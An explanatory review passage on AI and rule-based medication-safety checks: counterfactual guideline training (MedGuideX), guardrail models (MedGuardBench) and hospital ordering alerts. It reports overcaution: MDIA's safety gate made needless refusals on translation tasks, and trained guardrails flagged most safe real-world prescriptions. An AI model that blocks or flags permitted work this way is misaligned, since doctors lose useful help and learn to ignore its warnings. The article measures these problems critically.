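*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) drew its training cases from 841 clinical guidelines. A language model extracted recommendations and arranged each as a decision tree, and a converter turned the trees into 2,793 short programs. Each program takes facts about a patient and returns the guideline's advice, so the researchers could change a fact and rerun the program to get the new answer without using a language model.

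About half of the roughly 10,000 training questions state a patient's facts and ask for the advice. The others are counterfactual and leave out one fact. In an invented example, a woman with pneumonia and no penicillin allergy receives amoxicillin-clavulanate with azithromycin. The question asks what she should receive if she were allergic to penicillin, but doesn't mention whether she has diabetes. The model has to infer from the broader treatment that she does, then apply the guideline again with the allergy added, which gives levofloxacin.

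The researchers tested the result on 100 cases based on guidelines they had kept out of training. Each case had two edited versions, one that should change the advice and one that should not. They gave the models the relevant guideline passage. The table gives the number of cases out of 100.

| Model | Original right | Original and unchanged advice right | Original and changed advice right |
|---|---|---|---|
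| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66 | 47 | 35 |
| Same model, answers written by a language model | 72 | 52 | 41 |
| MedGuideX-9B, answers computed by the programs | 74 | 59 | 51 |

When the untrained model got the original case right, it also got the changed version right 53% of the time (35 of 66). For MedGuideX, the share was 69% (51 of 74). Although the training included only changes that altered the advice, MedGuideX also got better at keeping advice that still applied, so it had not learned to switch after any change.

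The untrained model was given the rule but still gave the right advice in only 49 of the 100 changed versions, so missing knowledge of the guideline can't explain most of its errors. However, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the cases, the edits and the reference answers, so some of the disagreements may be GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes.

MedGuideX also improved on four tests that other groups wrote. It gained 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning, 6.9 on MedQA, 3.6 on a test built from hospital records and 3.0 on ER-Reason. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than the ClinPivot results, but three of the four tests score diagnoses, and none measures whether a model drops a drug because of an allergy or failing kidneys.

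Most of the 8.7-point gain on MedCaseReasoning came without counterfactual questions. The last stage of training, which used only ordinary questions and rewarded the model for correct answers, produced 6.2 points on its own. Mixing ordinary and counterfactual questions in the earlier stage added the other 2.5.

### A second model that checks the prescription

A *guardrail* is a separate model that reads a prescription and either passes or flags it. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on 5,001 prescriptions of 87 common drugs. Claude wrote the cases from two drug references, and medical students reviewed about 10% of them. Each case includes a patient profile with 20 entries, such as allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The guardrail must decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and name the risks.

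The researchers trained guardrails on most of the cases and tested them on 729 prescriptions for 11 drugs not used in training. The best guardrails missed 2 to 4% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7 to 12% of the safe ones. The table applies the rates for three versions of Qwen3-14B to 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of them unsafe.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
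|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42 | 8 | 143 | 23% |
| Trained to write out each check | 48 | 2 | 68 | 41% |
| Trained with rewards for naming the right risks | 49 | 1 | 114 | 30% |

About 94% of the second version's flags were correct in the test, where about half the prescriptions were unsafe. When only 5% are unsafe, most of its flags are false alarms. The third version catches 0.8 more unsafe prescriptions per 1,000 than the second but raises 46 more false alarms, or 57 for each additional unsafe prescription it catches. That is worthwhile for a drug that could kill the patient, but not for one that might cause an upset stomach.

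Writing out the checks seems to have reduced false alarms. With standard training, a smaller Qwen model flagged 24.6% of safe prescriptions. The rate fell to 17.1% when the model learned to write the evidence on each risk before its verdict, but was 24.9% when the prompt supplied the check. An extra round of standard training didn't help. This fits the suspicion that some models in the cancer study approved drugs the cancer resisted because they had to fill in a short form without reasoning first.

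The trained guardrails also used the patient's details, mainly to clear safe drugs. When Khosravi and colleagues blanked the profile, the version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its checks flagged 29.8% of the safe prescriptions instead of 9.7%. It still flagged 98.6% of the unsafe ones, perhaps partly because the rest of the case can reveal the danger. One published example ends with the question of whether warfarin is safe for a man who "also takes aspirin 325 mg daily", so a guardrail can find the interaction without the profile.

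Results on real patients were much worse. The researchers took records from three public American sources and used fixed rules to decide which prescriptions were unsafe. Trained guardrails flagged 71 to 98% of the prescriptions that the rules counted as safe. The version of Qwen3-14B with the fewest false alarms in the table flagged 91 to 98% of them. At 91%, there would be about 860 false alarms per 1,000 prescriptions.

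Some of those prescriptions may carry risks that the rules don't cover, so the researchers treat the rates as upper limits. But this guardrail flagged nearly everything in both groups, so it barely told them apart. The researchers suggest that training on simple invented profiles led the models to treat any detail about a patient as a danger.

### Leaving the guideline to fixed rules

A fixed list of dangerous combinations is easier to inspect than a second model. *MDIA*, the medical system whose score fell by 13.8 points when its safety gate ran on every task, uses a short list. One entry is loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for a patient with a fever. If a doctor asks the system to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide to such a patient, the gate blocks the translation or adds a warning in the patient's language.

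The developers solved the problem of needless refusals by applying the gate only to texts that someone might follow as a prescription. The size of the drop is uncertain because the trial had only 50 cases. The system's score had a standard error of about 2.3 points on the full set of 525 cases, which implies about 7.5 points on 50, although comparing both versions on the same cases would reduce the error.

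Other systems leave the whole treatment decision to rules. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MedDEx. A language model reads the record and fills in a list of facts, ordinary code applies the guideline to them, and the model writes up the plan.

The researchers gave the code and a small language model the same facts about lung cancer patients. The code chose the same treatment path as the patients' clinicians in 79.9% of cases, and the model with its best prompt did so in 59.5%. Telling the model to reason step by step did not help (58.3%), and also giving it nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%. Larger models might do better, but the study tested none with more than about 8 billion parameters.

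The code's output depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. Agreement with the clinicians was 67.0% when the system had to work out the cancer's stage from the record, but 24.7% when the code received a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage. Similarly, a rule that bans amoxicillin-clavulanate after penicillin anaphylaxis applies the ban every time, but only if a model has first entered the anaphylaxis in the right field, and an old note such as "penicillin, rash?" doesn't fit any field well.

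Rules for different diseases can also contradict each other. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, into logical rules and had a program compare them. Only 37 pairs of rules gave conflicting advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs conflicted in patients who had two conditions. For example, one rule may recommend the drug for a patient's kidney disease while another advises against it because of her low blood pressure. When the program finds such a conflict, a doctor still has to decide which rule to follow.

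On a test of such conflicts, the program had an F1 of 0.861 and GPT-5 had 0.298. The comparison favours the program because the researchers built the test from the program's expert-corrected output, so it leaves out conflicts the program never found. A language model translated 80.1% of 565 rules correctly, and most of its errors lost the context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for everyone.

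### Alerts in hospital ordering software

Hospitals have long used fixed rules to check prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, diagnoses and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that grades hospitals on safety, tests these alerts. Staff enter 10 to 14 simulated patients into the hospital's live system, order drugs for them and record the alerts. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger a correct alert.

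Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the standard requires doctors to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the software, and the software to catch at least 60% of common, serious errors. A hospital can therefore meet the standard with software that misses up to 40% of these errors. TechTarget reports that 90% of hospitals met the standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018.

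Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, ran the test on a commercial drug database with every alert switched on and compared its score with the 2018 scores of hospitals that had installed the same product. Each score is the percentage of unsafe orders caught.

| Reason the order was unsafe | Every alert on | Average hospital |
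|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100 | 96.6 |
| Drug interaction | 100 | 78.0 |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100 | 36.1 |
| Patient's age | 100 | 22 |
| All categories tested | 94 | 65.7 |

Hospitals choose which alerts to show, and those choices seem to explain most of the gap. The brand of record system made almost no difference. Recent scores are higher, at about 75% overall. Leapfrog dropped allergies from the test because hospitals did so well on them, but language models still made allergy errors in RxEval.

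Hospitals should not necessarily aim for the 94%. Software that raised an alert on every order would do well on the test score, as it would on the avoidance rate. Hospitals that switch alerts off lose points for missed dangers but gain none for sparing doctors needless interruptions. Two of the study's five authors work for the company that sells the database.

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts that remain. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts at one Alabama hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. The override rate for all alerts that interrupt an order at the hospital was 81.3%.

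Many of the allergy alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress many of these alerts, but a record that a patient received a drug doesn't show that they tolerated it.

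More selective alerts can get a better response. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% otherwise. At the Alabama hospital, earlier use of the drug made almost no difference to the override rate, which suggests that many doctors there had stopped reading the alerts.

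How often doctors override a guardrail matters as much as how accurate it is. The version of Qwen3-14B with the fewest false alarms would flag 48 of the 50 unsafe prescriptions in the earlier example. If doctors overrode correct and false flags equally often, they would act on about 30 of the 48 at the override rate for painkiller alerts, but on fewer than one at the rate for allergy alerts.

A language model could in principle reduce the needless alerts by reading the notes and finding that the patient has since taken the drug without harm. But it would have to recognise that a warning no longer applies, and most models in MedPIC-Bench did this poorly.
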